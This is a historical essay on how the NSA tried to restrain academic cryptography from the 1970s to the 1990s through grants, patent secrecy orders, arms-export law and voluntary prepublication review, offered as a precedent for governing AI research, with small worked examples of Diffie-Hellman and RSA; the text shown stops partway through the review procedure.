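# The cryptography controversies of the 1970s to 1990s as a precedent for governing AI research

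## What changed in cryptography in the 1970s and why the NSA objected

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break those methods. For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all the serious work in both fields, in secret. During the 1970s, mathematicians and engineers at American universities and companies began working on both openly. Until 2000, the US government tried to restrain them through research grants, patents, arms-export law, voluntary review of papers and pressure on commercial products. Much of what it wanted to contain was knowledge, so the episode is an obvious precedent for cases where a state asks artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to withhold some of their work.

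### The NSA's two missions

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers the communications of foreign governments and safeguards the secret communications of the United States, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a background paper for a National Academies panel (Wallerstein, 1982). The two missions draw on the same skills, since anyone who designs a cipher has to know how an opponent would attack it. They conflict once those skills spread, because a good cipher on the open market protects a foreign ministry whose cables the NSA has been reading as well as it protects an American bank.

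Until about 1970 the conflict stayed mostly theoretical. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for newcomers to the NSA, records that the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States by the early 1950s and kept it for about twenty years. Private firms, many of them Swiss, sold cipher machines, but the market was small because governments increasingly built their own. Little had been published on the subject. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published a mathematical theory of information in 1948. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the NSA's internal history, dates public cryptography from that paper but notes that it had no market at the time. In *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979), the historian David Kahn counted a few hundred hobbyists outside the agency, who solved pencil-and-paper puzzles.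 In 1974, according to Nextgov's *How the Encryption Revolution Almost Didn’t Happen* (2014), Whitfield Diffie, who had come to California to work at a Stanford AI laboratory, was travelling the country to find anyone who could help him with his ideas. He ended up back at Stanford, with the engineer Martin Hellman.

### Demand from banks and computer networks

Commercial interest began with cash machines. According to Johnson, Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM in 1971 how to secure transactions from a cash-dispensing terminal. The fear was that a thief could tap the wire between the machine and the bank's computer, learn the message that releases money, and use it to empty the machine, which Kahn said held $20,000 on average. IBM's work for the banks led to the Data Encryption Standard, which the federal government adopted in 1977 as a cipher for its own unclassified data. Computer fraud was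 also growing, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to protect their records on citizens, many of which now travelled between computers.

This demand was still small, and people were arguing about a market they expected to exist. Boak observed in 1981 that nobody had rushed to buy the new equipment in quantity. In December 1980, a U.S. congressional committee put American exports of cryptographic devices at $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

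### Public-key cryptography

A conventional cipher uses a key, a secret number that both parties must have before they can communicate. Someone has to deliver it, by courier or registered mail. Armies and embassies can manage this, but a commercial network cannot, because it has too many pairs of users. A network of *n* users has (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, so a thousand users would need 499,500 separate keys for each pair to keep its messages private from everyone else.

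*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) introduced public-key cryptography, which lets two parties, Alice and Bob, communicate secretly without first having a courier deliver a shared secret key. The paper's method for agreeing on a key uses only powers and remainders, and it can be worked through with small numbers.

1. They agree, in public, on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
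2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. She sends Bob the 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He computes 5¹⁵, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 19. He sends Alice the 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's 19 to her own secret power, 6, and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. She gets 2.
5. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power, 15, and takes the remainder in the same way. He also gets 2.

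Both have computed the remainder of 5⁹⁰, since 6 × 15 = 15 × 6 = 90, and 2 is now their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to get the key is to work out which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8, a problem called the discrete logarithm. With a prime of 23, that means trying at most 22 powers. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a prime 200 bits long, Alice and Bob would each need at most 400 multiplications for each power they compute, while the best attack then known would need about 10³⁰ operations. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they had no proof that a faster attack was impossible.

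The paper also described a more ambitious system but had no practical example of it. Each user would have two keys, a public one that anyone could use to encrypt messages to that user and a private one needed to decrypt them. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied a working version, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a small example, Bob chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. He keeps secret a second exponent, 7, which he can work out because he knows the primes. To send him the number 4, Alice cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Bob can also sign a message by applying his private exponent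 to it. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, and only Bob could have made it.

The disputed method fits on a page, which made it harder to control than a crate of cipher machines that a government can stop at a port. A reader who had followed the five steps above already knew the method, and a programmer could turn it into a working system. It also relied on ordinary mathematics. Diffie and Hellman credited the central step, raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainders, to a suggestion from John Gill, a colleague at Stanford. They also reported that Ralph Merkle had independently found a less efficient way to agree on keys over an open line. British government cryptographers had discovered the method even earlier, in secret.

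The NSA was unsure of the value of public-key cryptography. Boak listed its faults in 1981: the keys would have to be around 1,000 bits long, the private primes needed the same careful storage as any other secret, and an impostor who inserted himself into the line could pose as either party. The last objection is correct, because neither Alice nor Bob can tell from the exchange who sent the number. To address this, the 1976 paper proposed a public directory in which each user would register once in person. Boak concluded that the agency was "not yet prepared to accept" public-key cryptography as the wave of the future, though it might find some use for it.

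### Key length

Key length is the number of bits in a key, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A machine that tests a million keys a second would take about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,280 years to try every 56-bit key. A machine a million times faster would try every 56-bit key in 20 hours. Extra bits add very little work for the user. Kahn noted that doubling the encryption capacity appears to square the number of trials a codebreaker needs, and inferred that codemakers could always stay ahead.

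This makes key length convenient for a government to bargain over. There may be a length at which a criminal with ordinary equipment fails to break a cipher and an agency with a very large computer succeeds, although that length rises every year as computers get cheaper. Key length measures security directly only in ciphers where trying every key is the best attack. The 200-bit prime above gave about 100 bits' worth of protection against the methods of 1976, because they included a shortcut faster than trying every key.

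### Why researchers published

Academic scientists had a career reason to publish because, as the U.S. congressional committee put it, they "work in a publish-or-perish environment". Many also believed on principle that the government had no right to read their papers before publication. Boak summarised their position as a claim to absolute freedom of research and a worry that even polite requests for restraint would discourage people from working on cryptography.

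Cryptography also has a technical reason for making designs public. Designers had offered mathematical arguments for the strength of their ciphers since the sixteenth century, but codebreakers kept breaking them. The field therefore came to trust a cipher only after skilled people had tried and failed to break it. This test works best if the attackers know the design. In the 1880s, Auguste Kerckhoffs had laid down the principle that the exposure of a system should not inconvenience its users, so all the secrecy must rest in the key. Diffie and Hellman added that many commercial users need a public, standard cipher anyway.

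Civilian cryptography therefore could not advance far without civilian cryptanalysis, the part of the work that alarmed the NSA most. Companies worried the agency less because export controls covered their equipment and, by Boak's account, they had little interest in publishing how to break ciphers.

### What the NSA feared

According to Wallerstein, the government was concerned that foreign governments might adopt published encryption techniques that the NSA would have difficulty breaking, or might learn from the literature that their existing codes were weak and replace them. It was also concerned that published work might expose something about US codes.

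The third fear, damage to American systems, ranked lower inside the agency. Boak told new staff that such damage was possible but less likely, and that the principal danger was that first-class American mathematicians would "educate" the countries whose signals the NSA collected. His lectures also warned against thinking only of the Soviet Union, whose ciphers were already sophisticated; other countries had more to learn. Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA from 1977, warned in 1979 that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage its work (quoted on a teaching slide from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL). Because Boak was speaking to colleagues in a classified document, his lectures are fairly good evidence that the agency believed what Inman was saying in public.

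American codes were vulnerable because governments keep cipher equipment for a very long time. Wallerstein reported that some machines in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last through 2030. The agency extended the machines' lives with small modifications. A published advance could shorten the working life of a whole generation of equipment at once, and replacing it would take years.

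Kahn thought foreign governments changed their codes far less often than the NSA believed. In 1941 Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. Several countries also kept their codes after two NSA defectors publicly named them in 1960 as countries whose codes had been broken. Kahn granted that more cautious states do switch. He also pointed out that cheap electronics had already given more countries access to excellent cipher machines, so some of the loss the agency feared would happen whether or not professors published.

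Outsiders could not settle the question because the agency could not prove its case without revealing whose codes it was reading. The congressional committee complained that the public was being asked to take "unnameable threats" on faith. Scepticism had some support within the NSA too. Boak admitted that, in classification decisions generally, his colleagues were "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists".

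### The security case for civilian encryption

Dual-use research has both beneficial civilian uses and uses that harm security. Cryptography is an unusual case because its beneficial and harmful uses are the same act, keeping a secret, performed by different people. Boak described "half-hearted attempts" at the NSA to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons research, and conceded that the public saw no comparable danger.

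Restricting cryptographic research also carried a risk, because it could leave American communications unprotected. American telephone companies had moved long-distance calls onto microwave radio, and a listener five to ten miles from a relay tower could intercept them with about $60,000 of equipment, according to a study for the White House that Kahn cites. Soviet diplomats did this on a large scale. News reports said they intercepted 100,000 calls a year around Washington alone, and the Soviet Union reportedly used American grain dealers' calls to gain an advantage in a large grain purchase. Wallerstein raised the possibility that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by altering financial data, and concluded that too much secrecy in cryptologic research "could actually impair national security".

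Some NSA officials had long agreed. Johnson writes that the discovery of the Soviet interception strengthened an argument made by Frank Rowlett, a veteran American codebreaker. Rowlett had held since the Second World War that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's. Boak reported a similar view that cheap, somewhat weaker commercial equipment might leave the country better off, since most military voice calls still had no encryption in 1981. The NSA's objection to public cryptography was therefore the more influential of two opinions inside the agency. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Keeping Secrets*, judged that the concerns of the agency and of the researchers had both "proved prescient".

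### Dates

The entries up to 1980 follow Wallerstein, Johnson and the report to the U.S. Congress.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | First inquiry into whether the NSA alone may fund cryptography research |
| 1976 | *New Directions in Cryptography* |
| 1977 | NSA visit to the National Science Foundation; an NSA employee's letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers; the RSA method; the Data Encryption Standard |
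| 1978 | Secrecy orders on two private inventions; Justice Department opinion on arms-export rules and free speech |
| 1979 | First public speech by an NSA director |
| 1980 | Public Cryptography Study Group |
| 1991 | Release of PGP, a free encryption program |
| 1993 | The Clipper chip, a government design for encrypted telephones |
| 1995 | Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over publishing encryption code |
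| 1996 | Transfer of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department |
| 1999 | Appeals court ruling in Bernstein's favour |
| 2000 | Broad relaxation of export controls |

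## Grants, patents and arms-export law as controls on academic work

No law of the 1970s let the NSA stop an American professor from publishing a cipher in the United States. In a January 1979 speech, Inman said that as far as he knew there were "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing such work domestically, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). But the government had three powers created for other purposes: it funded academic research, it could keep an invention secret when someone tried to patent it, and it licensed weapons exports. Other agencies held these powers, so the NSA had to work through the National Science Foundation, the Patent Office or the State Department. Its success depended a good deal on whether the agency was free to refuse.

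### Grants

The Defense Department's share of federal spending on basic research fell from 44 percent in 1952 ($72 million of $162 million) to about 10 percent in 1980 (about $429 million of $4.5 billion). By then the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds academic science, spent nearly twice as much on basic research as the Defense Department. A mathematician who wanted to study ciphers could therefore apply for funding to a civilian agency that had no reason to keep them secret.

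In June 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant, who also worked with the NSA, told Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme officer, that by law only the NSA could fund cryptography. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers about the claim. Six days later they replied that they could find no such statute, and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, wrote that the NSA tried that year to stop all the foundation's cryptography grants. The memoranda support a weaker conclusion than Pierce's, because the claim about the NSA's sole authority came from one grantee and the NSA's lawyers did not back it.

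NSA officials Cecil Corry and David Boak, who gave the secret lectures, made a similar claim when they visited Weingarten on April 20, 1977. They suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten answered that his lawyers had already looked into that. The visitors dropped the subject, apart from remarking that they would have to get a law passed. They also complained about *Cryptologia*, a new journal of mathematical cryptology, which they wrongly believed the foundation was funding.

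The two sides settled on a more limited arrangement. Weingarten agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but said he would not accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later Corry wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to help consider the security implications of grant applications. John Pasta, who ran the division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to judge security. In November he told Corry in writing that the foundation would treat any NSA comment as an ordinary peer review and keep it on file, and that the applicant could ask for an unsigned, word-for-word copy. The NSA could therefore hardly object to a proposal on security grounds without revealing its concerns to the applicant.

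Seeing proposals also did not guarantee that the NSA would recognize sensitive work. According to Johnson, the agency had reviewed Rivest's application for the work that produced RSA and passed it back without comment, because the wording was too general to show that it would lead to a method the government still regarded as secret. The Office of Naval Research had helped to pay for Rivest's work, so Inman asked its director to commit to coordinating such grants with the NSA in future.

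The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated complaints of harassment and concluded in April 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants. Pierce thought the review arrangement had nonetheless given the NSA control of the foundation's cryptography funding. Pasta's terms do not support that view, but the events of 1980 come closer to supporting it.

On August 14, 1980, an NSF official told Leonard Adleman by phone that the foundation would not fund parts of his new proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". *Science* magazine reported that this was apparently the first time the foundation had turned down a researcher for reasons unrelated to the merit of the work. Inman called Adleman the next day and said the NSA itself wanted to fund the research.

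In 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA run a small programme of unclassified university grants, worth $2–3 million, and told Inman that the NSF could then reduce its own support for the field. Adleman did not want the NSA's money. He asked what would happen if the agency decided to classify his results and he refused, and he thought he would have no due process if it then cut off his funds. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

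Inman told *Science* that Adleman's proposal and one from Rivest had looked like good ones to start with. Wallerstein gives a different reason, based partly on a memorandum from the NSF director's office. In that account, Inman wrote to the foundation in July and August that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman's question was fair, because an agency that believed this would probably not leave a grantee free to publish.

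The foundation funded Adleman after all, on December 9, 1980, but it added a condition. President Carter's 1978 order on classified information had taken away the NSF's own power to classify. The order also required agencies without that power to pass on anything their employees or contractors produced that seemed to need it. The award letter turned this into duties for the researcher:

1. Tell the foundation at once about any result that might require classification.
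2. Give the foundation the option to review such a result before publishing it.
3. Hold back publication during the review, for up to 60 days.
4. If the government classifies the result, help it to secure all the related notes and papers.

The duty to wait ended if 60 days passed without a decision. The first duty was more awkward, because Adleman had to guess what the NSA would consider secret in a field where the agency did not disclose what it knew.

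Rivest's university, MIT, refused the clause. It said the language conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981, more than nine months after Adleman received his. In April 1982 President Reagan issued a new order on classified information. Wallerstein reads it as leaving the first judgement about sensitivity to the grantee.

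The House Committee on Government Operations had meanwhile found "no law, policy or regulation" behind the NSA's claims of authority over cryptography research, and no evidence that private ideas in the field were secret from birth, as ideas about atomic weapons were under American law. It advised the foundation to reject NSA involvement on security grounds. It also revived Atkinson's idea of a separate NSA programme. The agency set one up and made the first award in fiscal 1982, but it gained no veto over other funders' grants. Hellman, one of the NSA's sharpest critics, was among the first applicants.

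### Patents

The Patent Office was not free to refuse. A patent normally gives an inventor 17 years of exclusive use in exchange for publishing the invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government could block the publication and withhold the patent:

1. Examiners with security clearances compared each new application with lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies had supplied.
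2. They showed any likely match to the agencies concerned.
3. If the head of an agency gave the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents had to issue a secrecy order.
4. The order lasted a year, and the agency could renew it indefinitely.

An inventor who wilfully disclosed an invention under a secrecy order faced a $10,000 fine, two years in prison or both, and could also lose the patent. The inventor could appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce. Three appeals had reached the department since 1958, and each time the order lapsed or the agency withdrew it before the Secretary ruled. The law also provided for compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order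 was appropriate.

The Patent Office rarely issued secrecy orders against inventors outside the government and its contractors. In fiscal 1979 it received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications already marked as classified when they arrived, mostly from the government or its contractors. The other 43 included the orders against outside inventors, whom the military's patent board called "John Does".

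George Davida, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a cipher device with the help of an NSF grant. Following the university's usual practice, he signed the patent rights over to an affiliated foundation, which filed the application in October 1977. A secrecy order reached Davida, the foundation and one of Davida's graduate students by mail on April 21, 1978. It allowed them to discuss the device only with federal agents, and gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

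Davida could not have complied fully with the order even if he had wanted to. He testified that he first heard of it by telephone, while several students waiting to see him listened to his end of the call. The departmental secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. The government still expected him to name those who had received the material, which would have brought his colleagues under the order. He worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

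The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the head of the NSF for help. Before a reply came, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* published the story and *The New York Times* picked it up. On June 15 Davida received a one-paragraph document that cancelled the order.

Around the day Davida's order arrived, the NSA obtained another against Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, who had applied in Seattle for a patent on a voice scrambler. The device would let ordinary radio and telephone users talk privately, and the inventors said it would cost much less than the scramblers already on sale. Nicolai accused the NSA of planning "to limit the privacy of the American people". The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and the three received their patent in February 1980.

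Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print and so could not be secret. He blamed middle managers who had no one to check them. He took personal responsibility for the Seattle order, saying that his reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler and that he believed the agency should "err on the side of national security" when it was uncertain. He also told *Science* that the scrambler had gone through a new review procedure that he set up after the publicity over Davida. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, since the two orders were issued at about the same time.

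The new procedure required a board of senior NSA staff to agree before the agency asked for a secrecy order. The House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the change but rejected the excuse, because the law made the head of the agency responsible for the decision. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

Inman also said that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal. He meant this as a defence against the charge of interfering with academic freedom, because in his view someone who seeks a patent wants to share an idea only for profit. Davida replied that the university would take the largest share of any profit and could spend it on research. The law therefore had a large gap. A secrecy order could reach only an inventor who applied for a patent, and it worked only if the idea was not already public,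 so anyone who knew this could avoid an order by publishing first. The orders also drew attention to the inventions they were supposed to hide. Inman complained of this in the Seattle case, where the inventors' publicists could use the NSA's wish to restrict their scrambler as evidence that it was worth buying.

*Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981) proposed keeping the government's power to impose secrecy orders on patent applications but narrowing it. The government would have to show that the threat from disclosure outweighed the social, economic and technical benefits. People with a civilian interest in cryptography would take part in the decision, and officials would help the inventor rewrite the application so that it needed no order. The report drew on more than 60 experts, who broadly agreed on helping civilian cryptography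 but disagreed sharply about controls. A Commerce Department agency sponsored the report while competing with the NSA for authority over civilian cryptography.

By 1987 the NSA's position had changed considerably. That year a patent application again led to a secrecy order, this time on a scheme by Adi Shamir and colleagues that lets people prove their identity without revealing the secret behind the proof. The order was soon lifted. According to Johnson, the NSA helped to get it lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency.

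### Arms-export law

Arms-export law, the third instrument, could in principle apply to anyone who discussed cryptography with a foreigner. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) required a licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, which included speech scramblers and cryptographic devices along with arms and ammunition. When someone applied to export a cipher machine, the department's Office of Munitions Control first sent the application to the NSA for a technical evaluation.

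The rules also covered "technical data", which included any unclassified information that could be used to design, make or operate an item on the list, and any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of military importance. Disclosing such data to a foreign national counted as an export even inside the United States, whether in writing or in speech, and the regulations specifically mentioned symposia. A professor who described a new cipher at an American university with one foreign student in the room might therefore be exporting arms data without a licence.

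The regulations exempted published information that was on sale or in public libraries. But a footnote required anyone who wanted to publish technical data to get the government's approval first. In 1980, a contractor for the Commerce Department pointed out that publishing information could violate the rules, even though the rules no longer applied to it once it was published.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on the new cryptography. He said that many of the papers needed government approval under arms-export law, and that the authors and the society could face prosecution without it. Meyer signed as a member of the IEEE and gave only his home address, but Deborah Shapley, a reporter for *Science*, soon found out that he worked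 for the NSA.

Scholars hurried to get legal advice, and some wondered whether the government would arrest them. The IEEE decided to go ahead with the meeting. Several graduate students had papers on the programme, and their faculty advisers presented some of these so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if the government acted, but it did not. Corrigan-Gibbs describes a Stanford professor and his students who were in this position in 1977, when officials thought that publishing their research would be close to treason.

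The Senate intelligence committee found that Meyer had acted "solely" as a member of the IEEE and that no NSA official had prompted him, despite the natural suspicion that the agency had sent the letter through him so that it could deny involvement. Johnson, writing inside the NSA twenty years later, supports this finding but makes the episode look less innocent. The agency had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public" and was discussing, among other ideas, using ITAR against publication. Meyer had been pushing this idea internally before he sent the letter. Nobody seems to have ordered him to send it, but he was threatening academics with a measure that his employer was considering. Inman, who had become director at almost exactly the same time, ruefully recalled the episode as his first public controversy.

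In May 1978 John Harmon, an assistant attorney general at the Justice Department, sent a legal opinion to Frank Press, the president's science adviser. Harmon concluded that the arms-export regulations (ITAR) were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially reluctant to allow one. Harmon had found few precedents. The closest parallel was the law on atomic energy information, which apparently nobody had challenged on free-speech grounds either.

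Harmon believed that the government might constitutionally require authors to submit cryptographic papers for review if the rule had precise guidelines and the right procedural safeguards. Pierce argued that the main safeguard ITAR lacked was a guarantee that a court would review each refusal. Pierce also concluded that a national security exception could not save the rules, largely because it was doubtful that Congress had authorised this use of them.

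The opinion did researchers little good for almost two years, because neither the Justice Department nor Press made it public. A House subcommittee entered it into the record in February 1980. Inman testified that the general counsels of both the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with the opinion, and joked that one hires "lawyers to give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken". He also testified that the opinion did not bind the NSA.

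Inman could also cite *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about rocket and missile data. A federal appeals court had upheld the export rules by reading them narrowly, to cover only data significantly related to specific items on the Munitions List. The Justice Department's lawyers considered the ruling but kept to their opinion, arguing that blueprints for military equipment differ from ideas about cryptography. No court settled that disagreement until the lawsuits of the 1990s.

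In February 1980 the State Department tried to reassure academics that the technical data rule did not cover general mathematics or basic theory, and that authors did not need approval to publish inside the United States. The rule did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and disclosing technical data to foreigners, even in a talk or an informal discussion, still required a licence. A mathematician could therefore send such an algorithm to an American journal without approval, but needed a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague before publication. The House Committee on Government Operations thought the statement clarified little. The department had sent the statement to about 1,200 manufacturers and exporters. By September 1980 it had issued no licences that year for cryptologic technical data.

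An incident in another field that same month gave academics reason to take export law seriously. Officials of the Commerce Department, which had its own export rules, told the organisers of a California conference on a new type of computer memory to withdraw their invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The president of the sponsoring society complied after learning that an offence could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Chinese scientists had already set out, and the department eventually let them attend, provided that every foreign participant signed a promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

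### What the threats achieved

The government never prosecuted anyone for publishing or presenting one of these papers, and by 1980 it had never prosecuted anyone under the penalty clause of the Invention Secrecy Act. The House Committee on Government Operations nonetheless saw a "vague but constant threat" to researchers in the export rules. It based this judgment less on known enforcement than on the vagueness of the rules and the NSA's warnings about the harm that public cryptography could do. Because the rules were so vague, a letter from a single government employee could lead a professional society to consult its lawyers.

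Some of the effects are on record. Students did not give their own talks at Cornell. Adleman waited four months for a decision that the foundation would otherwise have made on scientific merit. Some papers also disappeared. In March 1980 Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped to found *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that NSA officials had kept three articles out of the journal in its first three years:

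- Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories withdrew an accepted paper on how to break the M-209, an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after people from the NSA visited him.
- Scientists at Sandia Laboratories withdrew an offer of a paper on prime numbers relevant to RSA, after someone put pressure on their superiors.
- Deavours held back his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians solved Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA to ask whether it wanted any deletions, and about three months later a caller asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us".

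Deavours knew about the first two cases only secondhand, but if he was right, personal requests kept more cryptography out of print than any of the three legal instruments did. He did not mention a legal threat in any of the three cases. He was willing to shelve the Enigma paper, though he told the committee's staff that he had "wanted a decent reason".

It is much harder to estimate how many papers the controls deterred researchers from writing. The Senate committee cleared the NSA of harassment but thought the uncertainty over the rules was itself bad for creative work. Walling and colleagues expected researchers to avoid ideas related to cryptography if policy stayed the same, which could slow other sciences as well. They also reported that dozens of papers had appeared in the previous five years and that more than two dozen firms were selling cryptographic equipment. The field was plainly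 growing despite the threats. It might have grown faster without them, but there is no comparison case to test this.

The threats also brought the NSA unwanted publicity. Johnson reports that one faction inside the agency had wanted to do nothing about public cryptography, because any public argument could prompt foreign governments to buy better machines. The order against Davida drew reporters from Canada and Britain to a device that few people would otherwise have heard of.

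The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the attempts to restrict public cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". It asked the State Department to rewrite ITAR to meet the Justice Department's objections, and the NSA to stop telling authors "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why". The committee was not neutral, because its chairman, Jack Brooks, was the leading supporter in Congress of moving authority over civilian cryptography from the NSA to the Commerce Department. Inman complained about the draft report to Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, and Boland told Brooks to coordinate such matters with him in future. The recommendations were not binding, and in 1984 Pierce was still calling for a statute to replace ITAR's restraints on publication.

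Inman had already sought a statute of his own. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violations. The bill made no progress because Congress and the White House both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade. The NSA still saw some work early. Without any legal duty to do so, the NSF sent it proposals, MIT sent it results, and Deavours, who resented the agency's secrecy, had sent it a manuscript.

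## Voluntary review of papers by the NSA

By the end of the 1970s a few researchers and institutions were sending the NSA their cryptographic work before publication, each on its own terms. Inman wanted the whole field to do the same. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. According to the report to the U.S. Congress, he asked for a "dialogue" with academics. He also indicated that the agency would like the kind of authority over private work that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government in nuclear research.

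Inman repeated the appeal in his January 1979 speech, to a military electronics association. Some outsiders thought the government had too much power over private cryptology, he said, but his own concern was that it had "too little", a remark quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. He did not want to stop private work, and he set conditions for any limit on publishing inside the United States:

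- It should cover only a central core of critical information whose release would probably do discernible harm to national security.
- The rules should be as clear as possible without giving secrets away.
- The government should carry the burden of proof.
- The government should have to get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court with its own security precautions.
- Anyone who lost money because of a restriction should receive full and prompt compensation.

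The arms-export rules fell well short of this and, as Pierce noted, did not even provide compensation. Inman offered better safeguards than those rules did, in exchange for a new power over domestic publication.

At a House hearing in March 1980 he said it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to police ideas, and that no system would work unless the people it covered had agreed to it. He also testified that public research had so far produced no ideas that were new to the government. People at the NSA worried mostly about what the same bright people might discover in ten years.

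### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, responded to Inman's call. Participants at a meeting it held in May 1979 recommended a study group, which the NSF agreed to fund. The group had nine members and first met in Washington on March 31, 1980. Its chairman, Werner Baum, had been Davida's chancellor at Milwaukee when the secrecy order arrived. His co-chairman, Ira Michael Heyman, was a law professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley. Davida represented the IEEE's computer society, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel, was the only member from the government. The other five came from the American Association of University Professors and from professional societies for electrical engineering, computing, mathematics and applied mathematics.

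Schwartz told the group at its first meeting that it would make useful progress only if it accepted that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. Because of secrecy rules, the members would have to take this on faith, but they could accept it provisionally. Wallerstein reports that they had not wanted to be bound by security restrictions but eventually adopted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. They neither sought nor received security clearances, so they never saw the evidence for it.

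On May 29 Heyman set out the arguments on both sides and called a vote. The group voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint on cryptographic publications and to decide later, once it had the details, whether such a system was desirable. From then on the group spent its time designing a system, and it never settled whether the country needed one.

Cipher Deavours, the *Cryptologia* editor, attended that meeting as an observer and complained in a June letter to Heyman that few of the members knew any cryptology. He compared this to asking biologists to assess research in physics, and added that some members had worked as consultants for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that in mid-September the public members still had no copy of the Justice Department's 1978 opinion against the arms-export rules. They evidently learned of it before they finished, since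 Davida quoted from it in his dissent.

According to Pierce, the NSA proposed legislation that would rely either on review before publication or on criminal penalties afterwards. Both versions would make it a crime to publish a covered paper without a licence from the agency, and the NSA did not define the "core" of information they would cover. Wallerstein describes the mandatory option as requiring every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the field, to go to the agency first.

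The group decided against making review compulsory, partly because it felt unable to assess how much secrecy was necessary, and partly because it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. Its members would accept the NSA's word as a reason to ask authors to cooperate, but not as a reason to require it by law. A subcommittee's draft of September 1980 was only "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Under that draft, if an author and the NSA disagreed, an advisory committee would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The final version asked authors to cooperate and gave the NSA no new way to compel them.

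### The procedure

The group approved the plan on January 5, 1981, as a two-year experiment, according to Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. It was meant to work like this:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies, decides which research areas it wants to see and invites authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author who is willing sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
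3. The NSA returns it promptly, with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and explains the request "to the extent feasible".
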